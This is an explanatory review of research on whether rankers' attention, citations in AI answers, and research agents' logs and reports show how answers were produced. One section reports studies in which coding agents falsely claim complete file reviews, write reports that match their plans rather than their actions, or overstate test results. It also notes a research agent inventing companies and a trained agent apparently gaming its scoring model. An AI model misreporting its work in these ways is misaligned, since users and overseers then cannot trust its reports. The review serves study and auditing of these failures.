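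Averaged over nine collections, the 4-billion-parameter version scored 82.2 for the quality of its first ten results, while a 32-billion-parameter reranker that reasons and then writes out an order scored 78.3. The two also differ in their training, so the gap doesn't prove that writing out the order makes the results worse. The reasoning helped, since a version that used attention from the question alone scored 80.3.

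Attention weights did not reliably show how older BERT rankers worked, but in RE³RANK they determine the score by design. A tool could truthfully report how much attention each document received, though this would mean as little to most people as the laptop chatbot's penalties. The written reasoning looks more helpful, but Yan and colleagues trained it only to improve the ranking. They warn that it may not be readable and have not tested whether it is correct.

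## Do the citations in a generated answer show where it came from?

Answer engines such as Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews link parts of their answers to web pages. A link may show only that the system found a page that supports the statement beside it, so readers may be wrong to assume that the statement came from that page.

### Citing after, during or before writing

Whether a citation can show where an answer came from depends on when the system chooses it. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) describe systems that add citations after writing. In the simplest version, the model writes an answer without any documents, and a search then finds pages that support it. In another, the model reads retrieved documents before it writes, but a separate search supplies the citations afterwards. Neither search has any information about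 how the model arrived at its answer, so Wallat and colleagues call these citations unfaithful by design.

Many systems instead have the model insert citations while it writes. These citations can reflect what the model used, because the documents are in its input, but nothing guarantees that they do. The model Command R+ first predicts which retrieved documents are relevant and which it should cite, then writes an answer without citations, and finally writes a version with them.

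A system can also select its evidence first and then write each sentence from the passages selected for it. If the model receives only those passages, no other retrieved page can have directly shaped the sentence. A ranker that scores only the sentences it shows has the same advantage. But the model can still draw on its training, so selecting the evidence first does not prove that the sentence came from the selected passage.

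### Correct citations and faithful citations

Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful if it meets three conditions:

- The system retrieved the document.
- The document supports the statement.
- The document causally affected the statement.

A citation that meets the second condition is correct, but it may still be unfaithful. Their example is the question "What is the capital of Germany?" The system retrieves one document that names Berlin as the capital and another that praises Berlin's nightlife, and the model answers "Berlin". There are several ways it could have arrived at its citation:

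- The model takes the answer from the document about the capital and cites it. The citation is correct and faithful.
- The model already knows the answer and cites the document about the capital because it agrees. The citation is correct but unfaithful.
- The model already knows the answer and cites the document about nightlife because it contains the word "Berlin". The citation is neither correct nor faithful.

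Wallat and colleagues use the term post-rationalization for when a model already has its answer and then looks for a document to attach to it. A reader can detect the problem with the nightlife citation by opening the document. But the two citations of the other document look identical, and a reader can't tell them apart by reading it. The usual automatic check has the same limitation, because it uses another model to judge whether the document supports the statement and has no access to how the answer was produced.

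A reader who opens the page and finds the statement confirmed has good reason to believe it, even if the model didn't use that page to write the answer. Faithfulness matters more when the reader cannot judge the page. van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, give the example of a medical assistant that recalls an answer about drug interactions from its training and cites a document that happens to confirm it. Faithfulness also matters to anyone who maintains the system, because if the answer came from the model's training, correcting the cited document may not correct the next answer.

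An answer can also have correct citations in the wrong places. Wallat and colleagues give an example in which a user asks how long Gabby is in a coma in *The Choice*. The answer cites sources for the word "novel" and for the title, but not for "three months", the information the user asked for.

### Removing the cited document

The most direct test of causal influence is to remove a document and see whether the answer changes. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) expresses this as a score:

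score = P(statement | document present) − P(statement | document removed)

P is the probability that the model makes the statement. Suppose it answers "Berlin" with probability 0.99 when the document about the capital is present and 0.98 when it is not. The score is the difference, 0.01, so the document had almost no effect. For a rule in a company handbook that the model never saw in training, removing the handbook might lower the probability from 0.95 to 0.05, a score of 0.90.

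A high score is good evidence that the document mattered, but a low score is harder to interpret. The score measures whether the model needed the document, and a model can use a document it doesn't need. If two retrieved documents state the same rule, removing one may change nothing, even if the model had been relying on it. The model may also have taken "Berlin" from the document when it could have answered without it.

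Wallat and colleagues suggest altering the document instead, for example so that it names Bonn as the capital. A model that relied on the document should then change its answer or use other evidence, including its own memory. If it uses its memory, however, the answer will still be "Berlin", and the test won't show whether the model had relied on the document.

### Planting words in another document

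Wallat and colleagues therefore tested whether irrelevant text can attract a citation. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with better controls. It has three steps:

1. The model answers a question from five retrieved passages and ends every sentence with one citation.
2. The researchers copy four consecutive words from a sentence in the answer and add them to the end of a passage that the model did not cite for it.
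3. The model answers again from the altered passages, and the researchers check whether the matching sentence now cites the altered one.

In one case, the model was given five passages and asked who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. It correctly named Heath Ledger and cited a passage about him that mentions the role. Another passage summarised an episode of a Batman cartoon. The researchers added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to the end of this summary and ran the model again. It gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary, although the passage about Ledger was still there.

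Even after the change, the summary did not support the answer, because it never mentions the film and the added words break off before naming a role. If the model had chosen citations by meaning, the change should not have made it switch.

To measure how often the added words attract a citation, Khan and Bhuyan subtract the rate at which the model cites the same passage without them:

effect = P(cites the passage | words added) − P(cites the passage | words not added)

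In the main version of the test, the second term is zero by design, because removing the words restores the original passages, and the researchers had chosen a passage that the model did not cite for that sentence. For questions from the Natural Questions dataset, the citations for 52 of 371 sentences switched to the altered passage, so the effect is 52/371 − 0/371 = 14.0%.

The subtraction matters more in another version, where Khan and Bhuyan added the words to a passage that the answer already cited for a different sentence, and counted a citation anywhere in the answer. Without the added words, the model had cited the passage in all 69 cases, because the researchers chose passages it had cited. With them, it cited the passage in 58 cases, or 84%. The effect is therefore −16 percentage points, and the 84% alone is not evidence of frequent post-rationalization.

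### From 57% to one in seven

The widely repeated figure that up to 57% of citations are post-rationalized comes from the original 2024 test, in which Wallat and colleagues studied Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters. They took short statements from the model's answers, usually two to four tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), and added them to other documents. The model cited the altered document in 57% of cases when the document had seemed relevant but the first answer had not cited it, 55% when the first answer had cited it for something else, and 12% when it was a random document.

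The 57% is the success rate of the most effective version of the test on one model, not the share of that model's ordinary citations that were unfaithful. It also counts only cases where the original statement appeared again in the new answer. Command R+ could cite several documents for one statement, so it may sometimes have cited the altered document in addition to the correct one, not in place of it. *The Deterministic Horizon* nevertheless presents the 57% as a finding about current systems.

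Khan and Bhuyan's results from September 2026 are much lower. They tested the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and three search agents that other researchers had trained from it by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and receives a reward for the good ones. The table shows the effect of the added words in percent.

| Dataset | Original model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
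|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0 | 12.8 | 14.1 | 14.7 |
| QAMPARI | 9.1 | 13.4 | 7.5 | 12.2 |
| HAGRID | 14.8 | 13.8 | 13.6 | 18.6 |
| RAGTruth | 2.9 | 4.1 | 3.6 | 5.9 |

On two of the three datasets based on Wikipedia, the citation switched in about one sentence in seven. The rate was far lower on RAGTruth, which uses passages from the wider web and has longer answers. Khan and Bhuyan cannot tell which of these differences explains the lower rate, and they warn against treating a rate from one dataset as a property of the model.

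The training did not make citations more faithful. Most differences between the agents and the original model are small enough to be due to chance, and the only statistically significant one is R-Search's higher rate on RAGTruth. The study could reliably detect only changes of about seven percentage points or more, so it may have missed a smaller improvement. Citations probably didn't improve because the training rewarded correct final answers and, for R-Search, steps in its searches, but neither rewarded citing the right passage nor penalized citing the wrong one.

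Khan and Bhuyan propose using the planting test in training, penalizing the model whenever a citation follows the added words. This takes little compute and doesn't require another model as a judge. But it might teach a model to ignore text pasted at the end of a passage without making it rely more on the passages it cites.

### What a moved citation proves

The test shows that wording can change which passage a model cites, but not that the model failed to use the passage it first cited. In the first run of the Dark Knight example, the model may well have taken its answer from the passage about Ledger. The rate can also miss unfaithful citations. A model that answers from its training, without using the passages, and then cites the one that best supports its answer would pass the test every time.

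Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that the model may have switched citations because it followed its instructions too literally. They had told it to answer only from the passages, and the altered passage did contain some of the answer's words. They have not checked by hand how often this explains a switch. They also always added the words at the end of a passage, where a model may give them more weight.

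All four models are small and share a base model from 2024, so larger and newer models may behave differently. The agents were trained to run their own searches, but here they had to work from five fixed passages. This made the comparison fair, but it differed from the agents' training. Search-R1 declined to answer 52% of the QAMPARI questions, compared with 37% for the original model, and the researchers excluded answers that broke the citation format. The results therefore cover only the questions that each model answered in the required format.

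### How a model decides to cite

van Dort and Heuss looked inside another small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to find out what triggers a citation. They asked questions such as "What is the capital of Uganda?" and supplied either a document with the answer or an irrelevant one. They then copied parts of the model's internal activity from one run into the other, and measured whether the model became more inclined to start a citation or to end the sentence.

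Activity at the word "Uganda" in the question was an important signal. The question was the same in both runs, but this activity differed depending on whether the document also mentioned Uganda. Copying it was enough to restore or disrupt the citation. Activity at the answer, where one would expect a faithful citation to originate, was not among the strongest influences.

The researchers could also change the citations while hardly affecting the answers. Strengthening the parts of the model that promote citing restored more than 90% of missing citations. Weakening the parts that citing depends on removed 9 of 13 unwarranted citations and slightly reduced accuracy. Citing and answering are evidently partly separate processes in this model, and the decision to cite relies heavily on matching names. This would help explain why adding an actor's name to a text about the Joker can lead the model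 to cite that text.

The evidence comes from one model and very simple questions, and the most detailed analysis used questions that all followed one sentence pattern. On questions that required several documents, the model cited exactly the right ones in 0.1% of cases, and the same adjustment raised this only to 2.4%. The experiment also doesn't establish where the answers came from. A model could get "Kampala" from the document even if whether it cites the document depends on matching "Uganda".

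### How presentation changes the credit a page gets

When several pages support the same statement, the system must choose which to cite. *CITECHOICE* (Selvam and Ghosh, 2026) tested whether a page's presentation affects this choice. The researchers had GPT-5.4 search the web to answer everyday questions and saved the complete record of each search. From these records, they selected 113 pairs of documents that appeared in the same search results and supported the same fact.

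A language model then rewrote one document of each pair in two ways, as continuous prose and as structured text with headings, short paragraphs, and lists or a table. Both versions had to keep the document's facts and caveats. The researchers put one version or the other into the saved record, left everything else unchanged, and had GPT-5.4 write the final answer again.

The structured version received an estimated 0.50 more citations per answer than the prose version, which averaged about 2.7. The answers did not contain more citations overall, and the other document in the pair lost almost none. In one example, two pages both said that a passport must be valid for six months. The rewritten page received no citations as prose and three or four as structured text.

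These results show that the number of times an answer cites a page can depend on how the page is laid out and worded, so an answer that cites one page four times and another once does not necessarily rely mostly on the first. Selvam and Ghosh did not isolate the effect of layout, because the two versions of the page also differed in some of their wording. When they kept every word and only put each sentence in a list, the effect was inconsistent. It is also uncertain whether structure makes a page more likely to be cited at all, because the estimated increase of 4.5 percentage points had a margin of error that includes zero.

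A page's position in the search results affected citation less than the raw citation rates suggest. GPT-5.4 cited 85% of the pages that first appeared in first place in its results and 43% of those that first appeared in fifth. But search engines rank better pages higher, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of position. When the researchers swapped the two documents in a pair, the higher position raised the chance of a citation by 7.9 percentage points. In a further test with 56 new pairs, position made no difference.

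Citations also vary by chance. When GPT-5.4 wrote an answer again from the same record, it changed whether it cited a particular page in 15% of cases. Some of these changes could be faithful, if the page influenced one answer much more than the other. But a user who sees only one answer cannot tell which of its citations would appear again.

### Pages that the system visited but did not cite

Citations also leave out some of the documents a search finds. In Selvam and Ghosh's records, a search typically found 12 different documents and the answer cited 6. A system could show the uncited documents too. It could also record which part of the answer each source supports, as Rijo explains in *Explaining grounding* (2026).

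*The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (Strauss, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared the pages listed in search logs with those cited in about 14,000 answers from spring 2025. The models are now old, but the study shows that such comparisons depend heavily on what a company puts in its logs.

| | GPT-4o | Gemini | Perplexity's Sonar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median pages visited | 2 | 4 | 10 |
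| Median pages cited | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Answers with no pages visited | 24% | 34% | 2% |
| Answers with no citations | 25% | 92% | 11% |

GPT-4o appears to cite every page it visits. But 7% of its citations were to pages missing from its log, and Strauss and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's logs listed little more than the pages the model cited. If so, we can't tell from the log which pages the model read but didn't cite. Sonar looks worse partly because its log lists more of the pages it visited.

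Strauss and colleagues call the use of uncited pages exploitation because their owners get no credit, but they cannot establish from their data that the model used a particular page. They assume that every page in a log was relevant, when some may have been repetitive or useless. They also collected the answers through the companies' developer interfaces, so the consumer products may have displayed different links.

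*From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption* (Zhang, He and Yao, 2026) tries to estimate how much each cited page contributed to an answer. Its score, which runs from 0 to 1, rises when an answer refers to a page early, often and in many paragraphs, and when the answer and the page share wording. ChatGPT cited an average of 6.9 pages per question, with an average score of 0.27. Google cited an average of 12.1 and Perplexity 16.4, both with average scores of about 0.06.

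This suggests that a long list of sources can consist mostly of pages that added little to the answer. But a page can share wording with an answer even when that wording came from another page or from the model's training, and each page in a short list tends to cover more of the answer. Zhang and colleagues accept that their score does not measure causal influence.

An answer may also contain information with no visible source. Tannenbaum (2026) asked ChatGPT 16 questions ten times each for *From Prompt to Recommendation*, a study by a company that measures how often AI answers mention brands. For four questions, none of the ten answers had a citation, although established brands could still appear. Tannenbaum notes that this does not prove the model recalled the brands from training, because it may have run a search that left no visible trace.

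### What Google says about its links

Google's *Attribution and Factuality in Search Generative AI Features*, published in November 2026, explains how the company chooses the links in its AI answers. Schwartz (2026), in *Google Explains How Links Are Selected & Shown In AI Overviews*, reproduces the main steps:

1. For an AI Overview, Google checks that the ranked search results are relevant and gives the model snippets from them.
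2. The model may run related searches that cover different parts of the request.
3. The model writes the response from the results, then cites and links to pages that support it.
4. Google decides which supporting links to display, weighing relevance and quality against a clear layout and a diverse set of sources.

Google calls linking to supporting pages "corroboration". By this account, the response draws on search results, but a page gets a link because it supports the information, not because the model took the information from it. In the last step, a page that shaped the answer could also lose its link to one that makes the list more diverse. An earlier Google document, *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search*, similarly describes the links as leading to content that supports the overview. Google therefore promises that its citations are correct, meaning that the linked pages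 support the answer, but does not claim that they are faithful, meaning that the model used those pages to produce it.

Google also says it checks responses before showing them. Outsiders can't observe this, but they can compare the answers with the linked pages. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), one such audit, used a web crawler and examined the quality of the sources and the accuracy of the claims. Petrova (2026), in *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google’s AI search summaries*, reports an analysis in which one claim in nine had no support in its sources.

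In a *New York Times* analysis reported by Search Engine Land, 37% of the correct Google answers examined in October lacked support from their links. By the following February, this had risen to 56%, even though the answers had become more accurate. The analysis also found wrong answers with poor support. For example, Google said Bob Marley's home became a museum in 1987, while the *Times* gives 1986, and the linked pages either did not support Google's date or conflicted with it. Google disputes the analysis.

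The two results may not conflict, because one is a share of claims and the other a share of answers. If each answer makes five claims, and each claim independently has a one in nine chance of lacking support, about 45% of answers will contain at least one unsupported claim. The analyses may also have used different questions and standards of support.

Outsiders can also check where the links appear. In October 2026, *Google Puts Inline Links Higher In More AI Search Responses* (Southern, 2026) reported that Google was moving the links in the text of its AI answers higher up. But the following month, *Google Pushing Links In AI Overviews Further Down The AI-Generated Answer* (Schwartz, 2026) reported that the first link fell in the first third of an AI Overview about 50% of the time, down from more than 75% a few months earlier. These data may not reflect the latest change, but they show that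 even a company's simplest statements about its links are worth checking.

Causal influence is much harder to check from outside. Google could remove a snippet, run the model again and see whether the answer changes, or add four words to an irrelevant snippet and see whether the link moves. Outsiders can't run these tests because they don't control what the model receives. A website owner could edit a page and wait for Google to index the new version, but other pages and the model might change in the meantime.

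Strauss and colleagues want companies to publish a standard log for each answer, with the queries, the retrieved pages, their relevance scores and the final citations. Outsiders could then count the uncited pages and confirm that the system had retrieved a cited page before writing. They would also need to rerun the model without the page to find out whether it affected the answer.

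## What does a research agent's record of its work show?

A research agent is a language model that chooses its own searches, reads the results and writes a cited report. Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, describe the loop that agents such as Search-R1 follow:

1. The model writes out its reasoning about what it knows and what it still needs to find.
2. It writes a search query.
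3. The software around the model runs the query and adds the results to the model's input.
4. The model reasons about the results, then either searches again or writes its answer.

Some agents can also open pages and search within them.

### Four records and who writes them

A run can leave four records, and a model writes three of them.

| Record | Who writes it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
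| Log of searches and pages opened | The software that carries them out | It may be incomplete, and it contains no reasons |
| Written reasoning | The agent's model, while it works | It may omit or misstate what affected the model's choices |
| Summary of the reasoning | Usually another model | It may also lose or change what the reasoning contained |
| Final report | The agent's model, at the end | It may describe work that the agent never did |

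The model writes the queries in the log, but the software records that they were run. Users of commercial systems often see only a summary of the model's reasoning. According to *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026), a cheaper model typically writes this summary, which is far shorter than the original reasoning.

Entries written by software rather than a model can also mislead. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026) warns that a tool's output may leave out how much the tool searched or whether it cut off the list of results. If a tool searched only half of a collection, for example, the entry "no matches" would be misleading.

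### Comparing reports with logs

The best measurements of how far reports differ from logs come from coding agents, which read and edit files and run commands. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared agents' final messages with the logs of 5,851 sessions with real developers. In these messages, the agents mentioned about one in eleven of their actions. Omitting actions is not in itself a fault, since few people want a report that lists every file the agent opened. More worryingly, the further an agent departed from its stated plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan instead of what the agent had done.

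Some reports are false. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, had 12 models review sets of files and report the scope of their review. In 68% of 1,140 runs, the agent did not look at every file, even though seeing a single distinctive line of a file counted as looking at it. In 53% of these incomplete runs, the agent falsely claimed a complete review, and in another 27% it did not disclose that the review was incomplete. Agents that made the false claim missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had looked at every file. A user could detect the false claim from a list of the files opened, but not from the report alone.

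A report can also describe a real action but overstate what it showed. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that tested part of a plugin with a stand-in for the real program. The test passed, and the agent assured the user that the plugin would start normally, but the plugin still hung. A research agent would make a similar mistake if it ran three searches, found nothing and reported that no study exists. The log would list the three searches, and the user would have to judge whether they were enough to support that conclusion.

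### A complete log can leave out the criteria

An agent's report can describe its work accurately and still depend on a choice that no log records. Sharma and Suchdev (2026), in *How Web Research Agents Interpret User Priorities*, had two agents compare Microsoft and Alphabet as businesses over the next five years. One agent used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and the other used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. One prompt asked for special attention to long-term growth potential, another to long-term resilience, and a third to neither. Each agent ran each prompt six times, for 36 runs in total.

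Six of the 12 growth reports named one company as stronger on growth, and the two agents disagreed:

- Four OpenAI reports chose Microsoft, because they weighed growth against risk or predictability. One said that Microsoft had "the superior risk-adjusted long-term growth profile".
- Two Anthropic reports chose Alphabet, because they judged growth by its pace. One said that Alphabet's growth rate "may remain structurally higher".

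Both criteria are reasonable, and neither agent asked which one the user meant. As with the average film price in the database study, a reader could see how the agent had made the comparison without realising that another way was possible. Some reports mentioned the other company's strength, so a careful reader might have worked out that another criterion would reverse the result.

All nine reports that ranked the companies rated Microsoft the most resilient. The OpenAI reports cited its lower exposure to economic and advertising downturns, while the Anthropic reports cited its credit ratings. Someone worried about a recession might find the first reason more relevant, since credit ratings concern a company's ability to repay debt.

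To find out whether the priority also affected the research, Sharma and Suchdev compared the words in the agents' queries, leaving out common words and terms related to the priorities:

overlap = words that both runs used / distinct words that either run used

For example, if two runs each use ten words and share six of them, the overlap is 6/14, or about 43%. The OpenAI agent's average overlap was also about 43%, whether or not two runs had the same priority, and the researchers detected no effect of priority on it. The Anthropic agent's average was 41% for runs with the same priority and 33% for runs with different ones. A gap this large almost never appeared when the researchers randomly shuffled the priorities among the runs, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Neither agent's sources differed detectably with the priority.

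The OpenAI agent relied on the same few documents whatever the priority. Nine documents, mostly the companies' own filings, received 94% of its citations. The full log of a growth run would therefore contain much the same material as the log of a resilience run. It would not show that the agent had decided to discount fast growth for risk.

A log does sometimes give a clue to the criteria. Four Anthropic reports used credit ratings to judge resilience, and in each case the agent had searched for those ratings. This doesn't prove that the ratings decided the conclusion. The log also shows that the Anthropic agent never opened a page, which few readers would guess from reports that cite an average of 35 sources each. It wrote entirely from what the searches returned.

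The study covers one task on one day, and six runs per prompt may have been too few to detect small differences in the searches. The agents also had different tools and settings, so their disagreement may not come from the models. It still shows that the same stated priority can lead to opposite rankings. Sharma and Suchdev suggest that agents propose their criteria before they start, and that they state in their reports which criterion is behind each judgement and whether the user or the agent chose it.

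In *What Happens During Autonomous Deep Research After the User Steps Away?*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap between searches and conclusions across a wider range of tasks. They gave agents pairs of prompts that differed in one fact about the user, then scored each pair from −1 to 1, where 1 means the two runs differed in the way the fact would suggest and 0 means they showed no difference. The average was 0.15 for searches and page requests, and 0.83 for final recommendations. Of the 28 pairs whose requests showed no difference and whose recommendations were clear enough to compare, 27 had recommendations that differed as expected.

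The two averages do not share a calibrated scale, so 0.83 does not mean the effect on recommendations was five or six times as strong. Language models also did the labelling, and the surviving records of the human check cover only 13 items. The 27 pairs are better evidence because they show directly that similar searches can precede different advice.

### Tracing evidence through a long log

A log that contains the information a user needs may still be too long to read. *SearchAtlas* (Sang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that one agent, MiroThinker, ran a median of 103 queries per question on a set of hard web searches. A chronological list of these queries does not show which results led to later searches and which the agent abandoned.

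SearchAtlas turns the log into a graph. Each query is a point, and a line connects it to a later query or to the answer if that query or answer used information from its results. Software extracts the queries and results, and a language model draws most of the lines. Measured against 100 graphs drawn by people, the lines had an F1 score of 0.86.

The graph can show that the agent never checked one of the question's requirements, or that a name in the answer appeared in none of the results. Sang and colleagues combined such signs into a score. A correct run scored higher than an incorrect run by the same agent about 85% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A language model that judged the raw log did worse.

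Like a citation, a line in the graph does not prove that the model took the information from that source. A correct answer can also score low, for instance when the agent relied on a memory it had not checked.

### Does the reasoning match the searches and the answer?

Written reasoning could fill some of the gaps in a log, provided that it matches what the agent did. Zhou and colleagues developed three measures of this as part of a project called VERITAS:

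- **Reasoning and search:** whether the reasoning gives grounds for the query that follows it.
- **Information and reasoning:** whether the reasoning after a search makes proper use of what the search returned.
- **Reasoning and answer:** whether the last piece of reasoning supports the final answer.

The table below gives scores from 0 to 1 on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several pages. A language model judged the first two measures, and a simple text comparison checked whether the answer appeared in the last piece of reasoning.

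| Agent | Correct answers | Reasoning and search | Information and reasoning | Reasoning and answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 0.43 | 0.82 | 0.56 | 0.77 |
| Search-R1, with format reward | 0.44 | 0.83 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| ReSearch | 0.41 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.91 |
| DeSA | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.49 |

The four agents were about equally accurate, but their reasoning differed greatly in how well it explained their work. Search-R1 and ReSearch usually gave a good reason for a search, but they used the results properly in their reasoning only a little more than half the time. DeSA scored 0.26, which contradicts Zhou and colleagues' statement that all the agents they tested had high scores for reasoning and search.

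The second version of Search-R1 was trained with an extra reward for following a set format. After a search, it often named the next thing to look up in its reasoning without discussing the documents it had just received. It tended to keep searching until it reached its search limit and had to answer. A user who read this reasoning would learn what the agent was looking for but very little about what it had found.

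Zhou and colleagues call these measures of faithfulness, but the scores show only whether pieces of text agree, not what produced the answer. A model that could have answered without searching could still get a perfect score by correctly summarising a search result. Low scores are easier to interpret, because reasoning that does not draw on the search results cannot explain how the agent used them.

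VERITAS also uses the measures to train Search-R1, which is normally rewarded for a correct answer. Zhou and colleagues added small rewards for using the retrieved information and for reasoning that contains the answer. Across seven sets of questions, the average score for information and reasoning rose from 0.61 to 0.69, and the score for reasoning and answer from 0.81 to 0.87. The share of correct answers rose slightly, from 43.1% to 44.5%.

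Rewarding a good match can also backfire. When the reward for using information applied from the start of training, the score for that use reached 0.77, but only 43.3% of answers were correct. Introducing the reward gradually gave a score of 0.70 and 44.7% correct answers. Zhou and colleagues think the model with the higher score had learned to get high scores from the scoring model, in which case some of its reasoning only looked better. All the agents in these tests are small, with 3 or 7 billion parameters, so larger and newer ones may do better.

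### Do agents mention bad sources?

Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet (2026), in *DeepStress*, tested whether an agent's reasoning mentions when a source looks unreliable. They replaced the search engine with a language model that wrote a new page for each query, and they could make the page look untrustworthy, make it irrelevant, or fill it with errors. One page designed to look untrustworthy, about the composer Debussy, began "OMG you won't believe how Debussy totally changed the game", although its facts were correct.

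The researchers ran 12 systems on 400 questions under seven conditions. They then sampled 15,400 reasoning steps and had a language model judge whether each one mentioned a problem with the sources. The agents differed widely:

- Search-R1 and another small agent, AutoRefine, almost never mentioned any problem.
- SpiqaDR and ASearcher often mentioned irrelevant pages but rarely untrustworthy or false ones. When every page was irrelevant, SpiqaDR mentioned it in nearly 80% of steps on one set of questions and nearly 100% on the other.
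- GPT-5 nano mentioned problems more often when it had a higher reasoning setting. The pattern for GPT-5 mini was less clear.

Search-R1's lack of warnings did little harm when the pages only looked untrustworthy. The facts on those pages were right, and 78% to 80% of its answers were still correct. But when all the pages were irrelevant, its share of wrong answers rose from about 20% to 79%, so users who took the lack of warnings as a good sign would usually have accepted a wrong answer.

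The agent sometimes mentioned a problem without acting on it. When given only irrelevant pages, SpiqaDR declined to answer 38% of the time, up from 9%, but its wrong answers also rose, from 31% to 52%. A user who read the reasoning would still have had a warning.

The GPT-5 systems provide only summaries of their reasoning. If a summary doesn't mention a bad source, the model may not have noticed that the source was bad, or the summary may have left this out. The log can help show which happened, because these systems named a particular website or publication in their queries more often when the pages looked untrustworthy. This suggests they were trying to find better sources.

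DeepStress also shows that a log may have little to do with the answer. When every page contained false information, GPT-5 mini at its medium setting still answered 60% of the HotpotQA questions correctly. It answered 66% correctly without any search, so it probably knew most of these answers from its training. The log of such a run would list searches and pages that did not supply the answer.

The test used artificial pages and returned only one per search, whereas real results usually mix good and bad sources. Rousseau and colleagues also sampled reasoning steps at random, not only those that followed a bad page. Their figures therefore measure how often an agent expressed concern in general, not how often it recognised a particular bad source.

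### Showing and redirecting the work

In *InterDeepResearch*, Pan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) asked eight frequent users of research agents to carry out a search with their preferred system and describe what they wanted to see or change. Most commercial systems displayed some of the process, but the participants found the display too simplified. One could see that OpenAI's agent was searching or reading but not "what specific content it's searching for or reading". Others had trouble seeing how far the research had progressed, how one step depended on another, or which evidence supported a conclusion. Participants also wanted to redirect an agent that was going off course, instead of waiting for the report and starting again.

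InterDeepResearch displays a run in three linked views:

- A chat lists the steps in order, with a short description by the agent before and after each one.
- A graph connects steps that depend on each other's information, much as SearchAtlas does, but while the agent is still working.
- Cards hold the full text of search results, web pages and the agent's notes.

The cards let users compare the agent's descriptions with the original material. Users can also select a statement and click "Trace" to have another language model search backwards through the earlier material for evidence. This evidence makes the statement easier to check, but like a citation added after writing, it may not be the statement's source.

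The user can redirect the agent by clicking "Stop" and sending a message, which can quote any material on the cards. Pan and colleagues illustrate this with a recruiter looking for Chinese founders among a group of new startups. The recruiter traces one name, sees that the agent is searching haphazardly, and tells it to find a complete list of the companies first. Later, the agent reports that many company pages don't exist. The recruiter checks the list, discovers that the agent invented those companies, and tells it to follow the list strictly.

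In this example the mistake is visible in the record. A user would find it harder to notice that an agent had judged growth by its pace, because none of the three views is designed to show the agent's criteria. The criteria would appear only if the agent happened to write them in a description or a note.

Fifteen frequent users of research agents then tried InterDeepResearch and rated it 4.8 out of 5 for making the process transparent, 4.4 for letting them steer it flexibly and 4.3 for helping them find their way through the material. The graph was the most popular view, at 4.6. Some participants hardly used the chat, and some complained that tracing was slow. Several wanted more control, such as being able to edit or delete earlier information.

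These ratings show that participants liked being able to see and redirect the work, but the study had no comparison group, so they could compare the system only with their memories of other tools. Pan and colleagues did not measure whether steering made the reports more accurate or helped users notice more mistakes. One participant felt confident that the report was truthful because they had come to trust the agent while working with it, but that trust is not evidence that the report was truthful. The system also did well on two standard benchmarks, but it ran them without user intervention, so the scores don't measure the effect of steering.

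An earlier agent, Deep Cognition, was compared with competing systems (Ye, Cai and colleagues, 2025, *Interaction As Intelligence Part 1*). Users could interrupt it at any point and question or change parts of its work. They rated it 20% higher than the strongest competing system for transparency and 18.5% higher for intervening in real time, but only 8.8% higher for whether the results were worth the effort. Ye and colleagues also report gains of 31.8 to 50 percentage points over competing systems on difficult research problems, which they attribute to people and the agent working together. These gains are stronger evidence that steering the agent helps than ratings alone. But people who know a subject can contribute facts and search ideas, so the gains do not show how much the agent's account of its work helped them.

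## Do people use search explanations and understand the system better?

People have theories about how search works before they see any explanation. Thomas, von Billerbeck and colleagues (2019), in *Investigating searchers' mental models to inform search explanations*, collected these theories from more than 400 survey respondents and 11 interviewees. Participants understood that popularity, query wording and personalization affect web results, but they knew little about the roles of recency and diversity and misunderstood the role of payment. Juneja, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting users' needs for search result explanations*, describe the mistake as believing that search engines accept payment for higher positions in the ordinary results, not just for ads.

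Participants were familiar with the ranking concepts that results pages already pointed out, for example by marking ads or highlighting query words. Thomas and colleagues think this means more annotations could help. The evidence is weak, because search companies may have annotated the ideas that people find easiest to grasp. The "ad" label also leaves people to infer that nobody paid for the position of the other results.

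People form similar theories about AI assistants. In *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, 20 students used Microsoft's Copilot to research a cooking ingredient and plan a visit to a city. Most thought Copilot selected information by popularity, but they meant different things by popularity, including a page's search ranking, its number of clicks, how often a fact appeared across sources, and what earlier users had liked. Some suspected websites pay to be cited.

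The most common theory among the 20 participants was that Copilot runs a web search and summarises the results, which is close to the truth. Participants may have learned this from messages Copilot displayed while it worked, such as "searching for vegetarian restaurants near Soho". But the study had no comparison group without the messages, and none of the participants asked Copilot how it produced its answers.

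### When people want an explanation

Juneja and colleagues interviewed 12 people without a technical background in September 2022. At the time, Google offered reasons for each result behind a three-dot menu, and Bing had a light bulb icon that opened a preview of the page and information about its source. None of the participants knew about these features. When the interviewer asked what would improve their searches, they wanted previews, longer descriptions and signs that a source was trustworthy, but nobody mentioned explanations.

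In a survey before the interviews, the same people rated how helpful explanations would be for six kinds of search. The table shows how many chose each answer.

| Kind of search | Not helpful | Somewhat helpful | Very helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| A question with one clear answer | 10 | 0 | 2 |
| An open-ended question | 0 | 5 | 7 |
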